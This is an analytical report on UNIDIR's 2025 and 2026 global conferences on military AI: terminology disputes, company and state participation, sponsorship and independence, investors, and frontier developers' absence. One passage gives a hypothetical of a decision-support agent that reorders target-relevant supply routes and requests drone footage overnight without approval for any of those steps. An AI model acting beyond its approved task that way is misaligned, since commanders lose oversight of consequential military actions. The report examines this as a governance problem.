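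Arnaud Valli of Comand AI argued that regulation will almost always lag behind technology, and that rules in one country do not stop development in another. He said governments should therefore decide which values and legal standards are non-negotiable and work out how to maintain them in the meantime. Valli admitted that his company has to make a profit. He also pointed out that a developer may have no formal responsibility when a state adapts the developer's civilian product for war, and that commanders may lose track of what is happening when they combine systems from several suppliers.

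Valli's point about regulation is true within limits, but it also suits a company that regulation would constrain. Nur Sulyna Abdullah of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, instead concluded from the same delay that policymakers and engineers should meet continually and develop governance tools together. Sully, who called himself a "big supporter of regulation", raised the practical problem that AI in a weapon leaves no trace for an inspector to find.

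### The argument over "responsible AI"

Everyone at the conference could support responsible AI, partly because people understood the phrase differently. It comes from universities and civilian industry, where it includes privacy, social well-being and the ability to explain a system's decisions. Armed forces adopted it but shifted its emphasis to reliability, safety and governability, which roughly means keeping a system under control. This change is defensible because an army has different legal duties from a bank, but it causes problems when a company and a defence ministry both sign up to "responsible AI" and each believes the other has accepted its version.

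In a session they called a "semantic showdown", Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, an American research centre, distinguished responsible AI, which sets out what a system and the people around it ought to do, from AI assurance, which measures whether a system meets a given requirement. Assurance could establish that the updated vehicle-recognition program from the earlier example wrongly marks eight in every hundred civilian vehicles as military, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Engineers need responsible AI because they could otherwise certify a system against a harmful requirement, and they need assurance to check whether a promise to be responsible has been kept.

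Vignard and Pinelis further objected to the term "responsible AI" because it attaches responsibility to the AI rather than to the people who design, test, buy, use and retire it, which makes it easy to forget which of them had to do what. They also disliked replacing old terms with new ones. Engineers have spent years turning words like "safety" into tests, and a policy that drops the word may lose the tests too. Vignard and Pinelis preferred to ask whether a system is trustworthy, meaning that it reliably does what it should and does not do what it should not, when people use it correctly in a particular setting. Evidence can answer that question, but it has to be gathered again for each new setting.

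In its account of the conference, PRIO listed the lack of clear definitions of "responsible AI" and "AI assurance" among its main takeaways.

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

Translation makes the problem worse. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing described the difficulties of the unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue between Chinese and American experts on AI and international security. English speakers usually distinguish AI safety, which is mostly about accidents and unintended behaviour, from AI security, which is mostly about attackers and national defence. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. A Chinese expert who proposed cooperation on *anquan* might have meant preventing accidents, while an American colleague thought the proposal was about military secrets. The two teams also understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently, which matters in any discussion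 of weapons.

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua have run these talks since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), participants recognised early on that a lack of shared definitions was limiting their understanding of each other. Each side wrote its own definitions rather than trying to agree on a single set, and the two sets appear in parallel in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). This is close to the living lexicon that Afina and Persi Paoli had recommended after the Bellagio meeting.

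Progress was slow. In February 2025, six weeks before the conference, the teams met in Munich for their twelfth round. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to the glossary in March 2025 and only one more by January 2026. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the two governments had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024, and their presidents agreed to start a new one only in May 2026.

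Xiao makes a strong case for a glossary, which can keep two delegations from disagreeing because of a misunderstanding. But a glossary would not have changed Shen's mind about export controls, where both sides understand each other quite well.

### Agreement and open questions

The conference had no vote and no final declaration, so any claim that speakers agreed depends on the judgment of Afina and Mannsperger. Speakers agreed most clearly that armed forces already use AI and that its development is outpacing international governance. They also wanted to move from general principles to guidance that a procurement officer or a commander could use. Many supported including more countries, though for different reasons. Nakamitsu wanted developing countries without advanced AI to take part. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Diplomatic Academy stressed that states left out of a framework could later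 contest it, and that countries with military and technological power should not be excluded for political reasons.

Speakers did not agree on the role of human beings. In his opening message the Secretary-General wrote that people "must always retain control over decision-making functions". Afina, speaking on the second day, noted the argument that the existing law of war contains no specific and precise obligation for a human element. Jovana Davidovic of PRIO thought it more important for a weapon's actions to match a commander's intention than for a person to press the final button. She asked anyone proposing a rule to specify why it needs a human, what the human should do and at which stage of an attack. For instance, a record of who gave the order might be enough to identify a culprit afterwards, but preventing accidents would require someone able to stop the system in time.

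Afina and Mannsperger list the human element among the open questions, along with how to govern military AI that is not part of a weapon and which decisions belong at national, regional or global level. On technical matters, they ask how reliable a system must be before an army may deploy it, who should have the means to test this, and how to find dangers that arise only when an army connects systems that have each passed their own tests. On governance, they leave open what the UN should do and how companies should take part. Export controls are on none of the three lists, although they divided governments more openly than any other subject at the conference.

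## The second global conference, June 2026

UNIDIR opened its second global conference on 18 June 2026, the day after the General Assembly's informal exchanges on military AI ended. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) counted thirteen sessions in those exchanges, after which states agreed on little beyond the need for more sessions. The Assembly was to decide the next step in its session starting that September, so the conference was well timed for anyone hoping to influence that decision.

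Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, complained among other things that companies had hardly figured in the exchanges. Most of the big technology firms that supply armed forces did not actively take part, and neither did the United States or Israel. Governments talked about their own duties under the law of war but said little about their duty to regulate suppliers. Privacy International helped to organise a side event on technology companies and the military that week, so it was likely to find the official debate too narrow. But the complaint is plausible, since the exchanges were meant for states and firms had little to gain by speaking.

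UNIDIR gave companies much more room. Palantir, Advai, Dynamo AI and IBM Consulting each led or shared a half-hour session, and four other firms sat on a panel about responsibility. Microsoft co-sponsored the event again, as UNIDIR (2026) announced two weeks beforehand. According to UNIDIR (2026), the call for abstracts closed on 6 April. That was ten weeks before the exchanges began, so many speakers had settled on their subjects long before they could know what states would say.

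### Four themes in two days

UNIDIR gave Thursday to technology and Friday to governance, with two themes on each day. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) gives the full programme. On Thursday, "Technology 101" covered bias, testing, dual use and AI agents, and "Applications and integration" covered topics ranging from attacks on AI that reads satellite images to the mental health of veterans. On Friday, "Stakeholder perspectives" included investors, arms makers and speakers from Africa and the Caribbean, and "Reflections for the present and the future" ended with diplomats. UNIDIR put a full recording online, but for most sessions the written record is still only a title, the speakers' names and a time. UNIDIR took about a year to publish written reports on the 2025 conference.

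Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard, who had analysed the phrase "responsible AI" in 2025, returned with a session on the word "bias". The programme is the only written record of the session, but the word's ambiguity is easy to see. A statistician calls any systematic error a bias, whereas a lawyer usually means unfair treatment of a group. If an army tuned its vehicle-recognition program to answer "civilian" in doubtful cases, the program would be biased in the statistician's sense, but a lawyer would probably welcome it. If a contract simply required an unbiased system, the supplier would have to guess which meaning the buyer intended.

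Agentic AI was a separate agenda topic for the first time. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, chooses its own next action and often operates other software. Ulysse Richard of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs spoke about decision-support agents that remember, reprioritise and reach into other systems, and asked who is "in the loop when the loop keeps moving". For example, an officer might ask such an agent to keep a list of likely supply routes. Overnight, the agent could read new reports, reorder the list and request drone footage from another unit. The officer would have approved the task but none of these steps, and a rule that only requires a human in the loop does not settle which of them needed approval. Two other speakers discussed agents in cyber defence and agents that attackers turn to their own use. Each of the three had five minutes, which seems very little for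 a technology that was already changing the field.

In a Friday session, Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute and Nathan Heath of Syntony asked whether the law of war can govern deepfakes of prisoners of war. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to protect prisoners from insults and public curiosity. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this rule covers a fabricated video of a real prisoner saying things he never said, or of a prisoner who does not exist.

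UNIDIR says it builds the programme mainly from submitted abstracts, which made the conference varied and brought in people whom diplomats seldom hear. Two Kenyan officers, Abel Murimi and James Kimuyu, showed a poster on AI in military decisions, which UNIDIR (2026) has published with the others. They argued that AI in African forces was still at a development stage, and that human errors in introducing it kept armies from getting its benefits. They recommended better infrastructure, continuous training and clear rules. Having so many speakers left little time for depth, as no session lasted an hour and sixteen of the talks lasted five minutes.

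UNIDIR organised the 2025 programme around the six themes that the Roundtable chose at Bellagio. The 2026 programme did not use that structure, although data, trust and the human element still came up throughout. It also offered more to see and try. In addition to the company sessions, there was a stand where Jason Warner demonstrated the AI-Military Integration Database, which covers military AI projects, during both lunch breaks. There was also a panel for investors. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, spoke on the first day, and a panel on the second day discussed how AI connects with other disarmament fields.

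The only figure UNIDIR has given for the size of the event is that it "reached over 320,000 people worldwide". "Reach" usually means the number of people who may have seen something about an event, such as a post or a video clip, and it can include those who scrolled past. UNIDIR does not explain how it arrived at the total. Because the figure does not measure attendance, comparing it with the nearly 500 attendees reported for 2025 does not show growth. The number of people who came to the Palais des Nations in 2026, or who followed a whole session from home, is not public.

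### Three companies with something to show

Ben Fawcett of Advai, who had spoken about testing in 2025, presented the firm's "Model Arena" for defence buyers. The programme records only the title of his talk, but it closely matches that of an article he had published seven months earlier, so he probably made much the same case. In *The AI Model Arena*, Fawcett (2025) complained that officials have to compare proposals they can hardly verify, then pay for long pilot projects that often fail to provide the evidence they need. He proposed testing rival models side by side instead. The British defence ministry's version of the arena is meant to score models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, and to narrow a field of up to 100 suppliers. It grew out of a trial the Royal Navy ran with Advai.

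For this to work, the buyer has to write down what the system must do, collect test data that no supplier has seen, and run every model on that data under the same conditions. A supplier who knew the test images could train a model on them and get an excellent but meaningless score. The buyer also has to decide which errors matter most, and this choice can determine the winner. If rival firms had made the two versions of the vehicle-recognition program in the earlier example, the newer one would win on overall accuracy, but the older one would mark fewer civilian vehicles as military. An arena can measure both, but a ministry has to decide which matters more, ideally before it sees the scores.

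Beyond purchasing, an army could use the arena to rerun the same tests whenever a supplier offers an update, which would make the repeated legal reviews in the Bellagio brief much cheaper. A ministry with few engineers could also benefit if a larger ally shared its results. But a test can only cover the conditions its designers thought of, which may not include a small state's terrain. Advai's commercial interest in testing matters less than it would if the firm also made the models being compared.

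Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses data for armed forces and many civilian customers, opened Thursday afternoon with a half-hour demonstration by Michael Adams called "Building blocks for AI Governance". The programme is the only written record, so it is unclear which product he showed. Software firms usually use such phrases for functions like restricting who may see which data, logging each action, tracking which model version produced a result, and stopping a process until a named person approves it.

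Such functions would help an investigator reconstruct a mistaken attack, but they can also suggest more control than there is. A log can prove that an officer clicked "approve" at 02:14, but it cannot show whether she had time to look at the picture, or whether a tired person approving her fortieth target of the night would ever refuse one. heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* quoted the company as "very, very proud" of its part in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The same article described hospitals that use Palantir's software to manage beds and plan shifts. A company with both military and hospital customers has good reason to present governance as general-purpose tools, but controls that are adequate for managing hospital beds may be inadequate for approving attacks.

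Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM Consulting ran what the programme calls a crowdsourcing exercise during both lunch breaks, and on Friday afternoon she presented the result as "Governance with teeth: A live requirements blueprint for AI in security and defence". In engineering, a requirement is a demand precise enough for someone to check. "Humans must stay in control" is too vague to qualify, but a tester could check "The program may not add a vehicle to the target list until an officer has opened the original image" by trying to make the program break it. Writing such requirements together is a good way for diplomats, officers and engineers to find out where they disagree. It also addresses the complaint of speakers in 2025, who wanted to move from principles to guidance.

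Only people who stopped at the stand during lunch took part in the exercise, and the second session ended just as the presentation began, which left no time to resolve contradictions. UNIDIR's conference page does not include the finished blueprint. Without the text, a defence ministry cannot adopt any of it, and outsiders cannot tell how precise the requirements were.

Daniel Ross of Dynamo AI and Harjit Sajjan, a former Canadian defence minister, spoke on Thursday about making AI governance "enforceable" in government and business. Speakers in the company sessions repeatedly used words like "enforceable" and "teeth". However, none of these firms can enforce anything on a government, and a government that buys their tools can usually change the settings.

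### Suppliers and their owners

The panel "The responsibility chain" included Anke Allenhoefer of Helsing, a German company that makes AI for weapons, Emelie Roer-Eide of the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg, Michael Karimian of Microsoft, Alex Tsado of the technology firm Udu Technologies and Wafa Ben Hassine of the UN human rights office. The written record does not include what they said. Their employers' positions are partly known and are hard to reconcile.

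The human rights office works from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. As Joris and colleagues explain, these make every company responsible for identifying, preventing or reducing, and accounting for harm connected with its products, whatever its government does. Karimian had invoked the same principles at the Roundtable's public session a year earlier. Helsing has put more emphasis on the military's role. Digital Watch's *Pre 10* reports that its representative Benjamin Tallis argued at a 2025 forum that autonomous weapons are an evolution of existing principles of military command and control. If he is right, armed forces already have most of what they need to assign responsibility, which rests primarily with the commander.

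Both positions can be true, since a commander's responsibility does not cancel a supplier's. But the companies and the army involved know different things. For example, a cloud company might host a general image model, a defence firm adapt it to recognise vehicles, an arms maker build it into a drone and an army fly the drone in a region where nobody tested it. The cloud company may not know that the customer is building a weapon. The arms maker knows the drone but perhaps not the training data, and the army knows the region but not how the model behaves in bad light. If the drone hits a bus, each can point to information that another had. A chain of responsibility would therefore have to consist largely of obligations on each supplier to pass test results and known faults to the next. UNIDIR made a related point at the REAIM summit in February, when it said that industry's decisions affect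 accountability at every stage from design to support after deployment.

UNIDIR had scheduled a panel on investors before this one, as the opening session of the second day, with Samuel Jones of the Heartland Initiative, Aparna Surendra of the consultancy AWO and Christopher Chang of Simplex Heritage. Again, the programme is the only written record. Jones, the Heartland Initiative's president and co-founder, had spoken elsewhere at an event on military AI as a hidden risk to shareholders, which Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Military AI* describes. Three weeks before the conference, the Heartland Initiative also helped to organise a discussion of how human rights obligations in the arms trade change the risks for large investors, according to Geneva Peacebuilding Platform's *Human Rights Obligations in the Arms Trade* (2026).

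The argument for involving investors is that they can ask questions a government cannot or will not ask. A pension fund that owns shares in a technology company can demand to know which armies use its products, vote against directors, or sell the shares. It may do so out of self-interest, because a scandal or a lawsuit would cost it money. UNIDIR was ahead of other organisers in involving investors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews, found that people working on AI governance had paid investors little attention. The investor network PRI complained that investors were largely absent from the stage at another UN meeting on AI in Geneva the following month.

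It is less certain how much investors could achieve. Most of those at the Oxford roundtables held shares in listed companies, where shareholder pressure works. Many newer defence firms belong to founders and venture capital funds that invested because they expect military sales to grow, so these owners are unlikely to ask the firms to sell less. Even in a listed company, a fund that sells its shares in protest passes them to a buyer who is less concerned. Investors may be better able to get information from companies than to stop a military sale.

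### Mutual interest between Washington and Beijing

The US-China session is the best documented of the conference, because speakers from both sides gave accounts of it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had spoken in 2025 about the word *anquan*, appeared with R. David Edelman of MIT and Brookings and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation. Xiao is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs an unofficial dialogue with Brookings. According to CISS (2026), she presented the dialogue's findings and experience. The two teams had met again in Geneva on 17 June.

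In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at the conference, Edelman said he had told the audience that the technology was changing too fast for governments to keep up, and that governments wanted the conversation. The dialogue, he said, takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither country wants AI to draw it into an unintended war, and neither wants armed groups to use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The main obstacle was the rest of the relationship, which can turn bad for reasons unrelated to AI.

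He argued that unofficial talks are useful because governments can deny any connection with them. Experts can try out an idea without a minister losing face if it fails. Officials also lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. He compared such talks to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments were free to use or ignore.

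The same freedom makes the benefits hard to prove. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits such dialogues with helping to prepare an official meeting between the two governments in Geneva. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who interviewed Edelman, called the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks, apparently the same meeting, "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Unofficial talks may have helped bring the governments together, but they did not ensure that either was ready. Hass wanted diplomats to agree on the agenda before the next round, which the two presidents had promised in May. UNIDIR strengthened its own link with the Chinese side by signing a partnership agreement with Tsinghua when its director, Robin Geiss, visited Beijing from 30 June to 3 July (UNIDIR, 2026).

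Edelman also reported a suggestion he had heard in the corridors for an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He saw its appeal, especially for poorer countries that have to live with rules written elsewhere, but he doubted that a single body could do the job. He said international organisations might be even slower than governments, which were already struggling. He also pointed out that "intergovernmental" in UN usage generally means that companies and civil society are not invited, although private firms invented AI, with much help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it.

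### The closing panels

His warning applied rather well to the end of the conference. UNIDIR let states speak last, filling the final hour and 40 minutes with two panels on the way ahead, made up entirely of diplomats. Yasmin Afina moderated one on a "multi-layered approach" to governing AI in defence, with Denis Zhuikov of Russia, Claudio Leopoldino of Brazil and Mahmoud ElNasharty of Egypt. Giacomo Persi Paoli moderated the other, on stakeholders' roles, with the French ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury, the South Korean ambassador Si-jin Song and China's Shen Jian. It included no company, researcher or campaign group. UNIDIR may have wanted to hear how governments saw the other stakeholders' roles, which was reasonable after the others had spoken for two days.

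The programme is the only written record of both panels. A Russian diplomat joined a discussion of how to govern military AI, although Russia had voted against the resolution that set up the informal exchanges. The United States had also voted against it, and no American official appeared on the programme.

Shen set out his position that week in a speech to the informal exchanges on 15 June. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that he called military AI an irreversible trend, wanted the United Nations to play an appropriate role, and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. He also asked for a framework with universal participation and based on consensus. The summary does not mention companies, or the export controls that were his main complaint at the 2025 conference.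 Requiring consensus would let any one state block a rule, and the exchanges had just ended without agreement on what to do next.

Joris and colleagues report that, during the exchanges, Persi Paoli argued that states should build on the rules and principles they have already adopted for AI in general, instead of starting again for the military. This would save time and bring in duties for companies that civilian AI law already contains. But the European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so governments would have to extend such rules to their armies, which some of them had deliberately exempted. In a lecture at Tsinghua two weeks after the conference, Geiss also said that a global convention remained unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue that included industry, Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is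 coming’*.

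## Which companies and states took part

Several kinds of company have taken part, but very few of them train the most capable AI models. The table below lists these companies and the states whose serving officials took part. It draws on the Roundtable's web page, where UNIDIR names 26 members, and on the programmes of the two conferences. It leaves out UNIDIR staff, former officials, poster authors and people who work for international organisations.

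| | Roundtable members | Speakers in 2025 | Speakers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Microsoft, Fujitsu, Hitachi America | Microsoft, Google, Hitachi America | Microsoft, IBM Consulting, Cisco, Hitachi America |
| Defence AI firms | Advai, Cassi AI | Advai, Comand AI | Advai, Helsing, Palantir |
| Arms makers | None | None | Kongsberg, Defence Industries Corporation of Nigeria |
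| Other firms | None | Mozilla, Volvo Cars | Dynamo AI, Udu Technologies, Keystone Group, Kryterion, Syntony, AWO, Simplex Heritage |
| States with serving officials | Kenya, Netherlands, Singapore | China, Denmark, France, Indonesia, Italy, Netherlands, Nigeria, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Trinidad and Tobago, United Arab Emirates | Brazil, China, Egypt, France, Kenya, Russia, South Korea (officials from Pakistan and the United Kingdom spoke only for themselves) |

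Some of the sorting is a matter of judgment. Helsing could also count as an arms maker, for example, and Palantir and Advai have civilian customers too. The Defence Industries Corporation of Nigeria belongs to the Nigerian state, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a non-profit foundation.

According to UNIDIR's programme, eight of the 53 outside speakers at the 2025 conference worked for companies. In 2026, 16 of 60 did, counting the small consultancies and the investment firm, for which the programme gives only names. Most of the growth came from defence companies and small firms. Two arms makers had speakers in 2026, up from none the year before. Among the large technology firms, IBM and Cisco were new in 2026, and Google did not return.

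Only Microsoft, Advai and Hitachi America appear in all three columns. Michael Karimian represented Microsoft each time, Ben Fawcett represented Advai, and Kazuo Noguchi represented Hitachi America.

### Which governments spoke

Officials from 13 states spoke at the 2025 conference and officials from seven spoke at the 2026 conference, not counting the two who spoke in a personal capacity. China, France and South Korea were the only states with official speakers at both. The Netherlands had two officials on the 2025 programme and none in 2026.

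According to UNIDIR, the 2025 conference included under-represented perspectives from all five of the UN's regional groups. The speakers as a whole came from all five groups, but the officials did not. Of the 13 states whose officials spoke, seven belonged to the Asia-Pacific group and none to the Eastern European group, which includes Russia. The only speaker from an institution in that region was Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Diplomatic Academy. In 2026 a Russian diplomat spoke, so officials from all five groups took part, although there were fewer officials overall.

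Ambassador Shen Jian and two scholars, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, represented China in both years. Both scholars are on the Roundtable, as is Kozyulin. A researcher from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, also spoke in 2026. The distinction between scholars and officials is not sharp here, since the Diplomatic Academy belongs to Russia's foreign ministry and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a state body.

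No serving American official spoke at either conference or appears on the public list of members. Many Americans from companies, universities and think tanks took part, and some of them work for institutions with ties to the government. Nate Allen, a Roundtable member, teaches at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Department of Defense. Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does much of its research for the American government.

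The United States, UNIDIR's second-largest donor in 2024 with almost $1.8 million, also froze its funding in early 2025, which immediately affected six staff positions, according to UNIDIR (2025). It gave $149,589 for that year, and UNIDIR refunded it twice that amount. There is no evidence that the freeze is why no US official spoke, but both are consistent with a US withdrawal from UN discussions of military AI.

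### Who is missing from the record

Most of the people at the conferences were not on the programme. In its annual report, UNIDIR counted more than 500 participants in Geneva in 2025 and another 6,000 online, so the "nearly 500" in its earlier account may have been the people attending in person. If so, almost nine in ten of them did not speak. For example, Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, announced that its senior researcher Branka Marijan would attend in 2025, but she is not among the speakers. An employee of any AI company could also have sat in the audience without appearing in any public record.

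The online figure is harder to interpret because UNIDIR does not say whether it includes everyone who opened the livestream. If it does, far fewer people will have followed a whole session. The figure matters for the institute's reputation because the conference accounted for almost a third of the participants UNIDIR reported for all its events that year.

The only figure for 2026 is a "reach" of 320,000. UNIDIR stated in its *Call for financial contributions* (2026) that the 2025 conference had reached over half a million people. If UNIDIR measured both years the same way, reach fell by more than a third.

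The Roundtable's list of members leaves out those who prefer not to be named. It also has no date and does not show who attended the Bellagio or Seoul meetings. Of the 26 people listed, 13 are researchers and only six work for companies. Industry was one of the two main groups at Bellagio, so some of the unnamed members may well be company employees.

A company's name in the table means only that one of its employees took part. UNIDIR marked three speakers in 2026 as appearing strictly in a personal capacity: a British civil servant, an official from Pakistan's cyber emergency team and an African Union employee. It did not mark the company speakers this way, but nothing suggests that their employers accepted any obligation by sending them.

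### Sponsors and independence

Microsoft and Advai both supported the 2025 conference and spoke at it. UNIDIR describes the event as a platform for "independent, neutral and expert-led dialogue", so it matters how much influence the two companies' support gave them.

Microsoft raised its contribution from $215,000 in 2024 to $250,000 in 2025, about 2% of that year's voluntary contributions. It probably funded a larger share of the AI work. UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which runs the meetings, had 20.5 of the institute's 77 posts in 2025. If the programme's costs were proportional to its staff, it spent about $3.6 million, and Microsoft's contribution would have covered about 7% of that if it all went to the programme. A better estimate is not possible because the accounts give totals by donor, not by project. Microsoft gave $30,000 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $125,000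 in the same quarter of 2025, although more may have followed.

Afina and Mannsperger thank Advai for supporting the conference, but Advai does not appear in the accounts for 2025 or early 2026. It may have helped in kind, as UNIDIR invites donors to do in *Funding and support*. The value of its support is not public.

The objection to such sponsorship is that a sponsor can influence a discussion without giving orders, by being there early, when people are still deciding what the problem is. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, explain how this works for international norms, the unwritten rules that states come to expect each other to follow. "Norm entrepreneurs" first propose a way of framing an issue, others adopt and alter it, and eventually it becomes habit. Their paper is mainly about states, but a company could do the same.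 If most company speakers talk about testing and reliability, delegates may come to see military AI as chiefly a problem of quality control, and pay less attention to whether a company should sell to a particular army at all.

Several facts support the objection. Advai was the only company with two speakers in 2025, and one of them had 35 minutes alone to explain why armies need the kind of testing Advai sells. UNIDIR's press release before the event quoted both its own director and a Microsoft vice-president, Amy Hogan-Burney, who said the company was "proud to support" the initiative. Karimian also sat on the jury for the abstracts.

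UNIDIR received more than 245 abstracts from authors of 53 nationalities, and the programme had 18 talks outside the panels. Even if all 18 began as abstracts, fewer than one in ten abstracts led to a talk, although some others became posters. All five jurors are listed members of the Roundtable, as are Fawcett and Noguchi, who each gave one of the 18 talks. If those talks came through the open call, the jurors were judging proposals from fellow members. That would be a more general weakness than Microsoft's presence on the jury, because it would favour people UNIDIR already knows, whether or not they have money.

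However, membership of the Roundtable seems to explain repeat invitations better than donations to UNIDIR do. Hitachi America has taken part as regularly as Microsoft and Advai but does not appear among UNIDIR's donors in 2024 or 2025. Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry has been almost as visible as Karimian. He is a member of the Roundtable, sat on the jury, spoke alongside Karimian at UNIDIR's New York event in 2024 and gave a talk in 2026. His government is not a listed donor for 2024 or 2025 either.

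Governments give UNIDIR much more than companies do. France, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea all fund its AI work, and their ambassadors filled four of the six seats on the 2025 panel about trust. China and Pakistan, which are among the smaller donors, had the other two. Germany, one of UNIDIR's two largest donors, and Switzerland also fund the AI work, but neither had an official on either programme.

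UNIDIR would answer the objection by saying that it controls the programme and needs voluntary money. Its terms for sponsors support the first claim. In its 2025 call, UNIDIR set no minimum amount and promised to acknowledge all supporters publicly. It planned to spend the money on travel, particularly for speakers from poorer countries, and on publicity and publications. In 2026, it offered donors a logo on the event page. Neither call offered donors any say over topics or speakers. In 2026, donors could contribute until 24 May, almost seven weeks after the deadline for abstracts, which would have made it harder to exchange money for a talk. That does not apply to panels, because UNIDIR can invite people to them at any time.

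The regular UN budget pays for only two posts at UNIDIR, so even the post of head of the programme that runs the AI meetings depends on donors. After an assessment in December 2024, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs concluded that covering the institute's "irreducible core" would mean paying for five more posts from the regular budget, including the programme head's. By mid-2026 UNIDIR was instead trying to avoid a 20% cut to the money it already received.

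UNIDIR has tried to attract more private donors and says it applies revised guiding principles when dealing with them. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of private and other non-state donors rose from two to nine, but together they provided only 2% of donor revenue. Microsoft gave about three-quarters of that 2%. Several corporate sponsors giving similar amounts would each matter less, so relying on one company is a bigger problem for UNIDIR's independence than the sum involved. UNIDIR could deal with most of the remaining doubt by publishing what each sponsor gives to each conference and by keeping sponsors' employees off the jury.

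Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the UNIDIR meetings. Campaigners have concentrated on the states. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military*, for example, makes recommendations for the informal exchanges. Criticism of comparable forums is easier to find. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI by 2024. They reported that critics mainly faulted the first REAIM summit's call to action and the US political declaration for not defining "responsible AI". Others questioned whether initiatives led by the OECD could be representative, given its limited membership and the dominance of the Group of Seven rich democracies. Sweijs advises the secretariat of a commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry set up, so he is not a detached observer.

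The complaint about definitions applies only partly to UNIDIR, which gave speakers time in both years to analyse words such as "responsible" and "bias". The complaint about membership applies to the Roundtable, whose members UNIDIR chooses, but not to the conferences, which anyone could join. Sweijs and Romansky also describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes support for a norm to improve its reputation or gain access to discussions, without changing its behaviour. A company could gain the same benefits from a place on a UN panel without changing its behaviour, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

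### Why most frontier developers were absent

No speaker at either conference came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or a Chinese model developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. These companies are not on the public list of Roundtable members either, though an unnamed member could work for one of them. Google is the clear exception among frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), and it spoke only in 2025.

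There is good evidence that the focus on military AI kept some companies away, at least at first. Afina and Persi Paoli explained that the Roundtable began with military AI and that the 2025 conference inherited its themes. Companies that sell to armed forces had an obvious reason to come, while a company that mainly sold chatbots to offices had less to contribute. Military suppliers had also gone to similar events, such as the first REAIM summit in 2023, where Gizmodo reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke about Ukraine's use of AI to identify targets.

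This explanation is weaker for 2026. By then the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, so military AI had become part of their business. UNIDIR had also widened its range of topics. Its webinars before the second conference covered biosecurity and frontier systems, and it chose the speakers from people who had submitted abstracts.

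The frontier developers also had other places to discuss security with governments. Google, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*. South Korea hosted REAIM in the same city less than four months later. Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed a meeting of government AI safety experts in San Francisco in November 2024. TIME's article on that meeting mentioned nuclear, chemical and biological security as well as conventional military capabilities, so the subjects overlapped with UNIDIR's.

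Those meetings offered frontier developers more than UNIDIR's did. The governments involved were setting up institutes to test the companies' models, and some could regulate the companies, while UNIDIR can do neither. The evidence shows that developers attended those meetings, but not that this kept them away from Geneva. Google made commitments in Seoul and spoke at the Palais des Nations ten months later.

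The way UNIDIR fills its programme probably affected which companies took part. An open call for abstracts suits researchers and small firms that want an audience. A company like OpenAI can reach governments without giving a five-minute talk in Geneva. If nobody at such a company submits an abstract, UNIDIR has to invite it to a panel. It is not public whether UNIDIR did so or whether any developer declined.

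Other explanations are guesses. Some developers may not have wanted to draw attention to their military work, but there is no evidence that this affected their decisions about UNIDIR. Microsoft's role as partner might have put off its competitors, but Google attended in 2025.

The absence of Chinese developers is harder to explain. They can't have gone to the San Francisco meeting instead, because China was not part of the network behind it. Chinese diplomats and scholars have consistently attended UNIDIR's meetings, so Beijing was evidently not boycotting them. The companies may leave military questions to the government, but no public record confirms this.

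Few speakers in 2026 could have described from first-hand experience how an AI developer decides which military customers to accept, what it changes for those customers, or how it tests a new model for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

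## Nuclear weapons in the discussions

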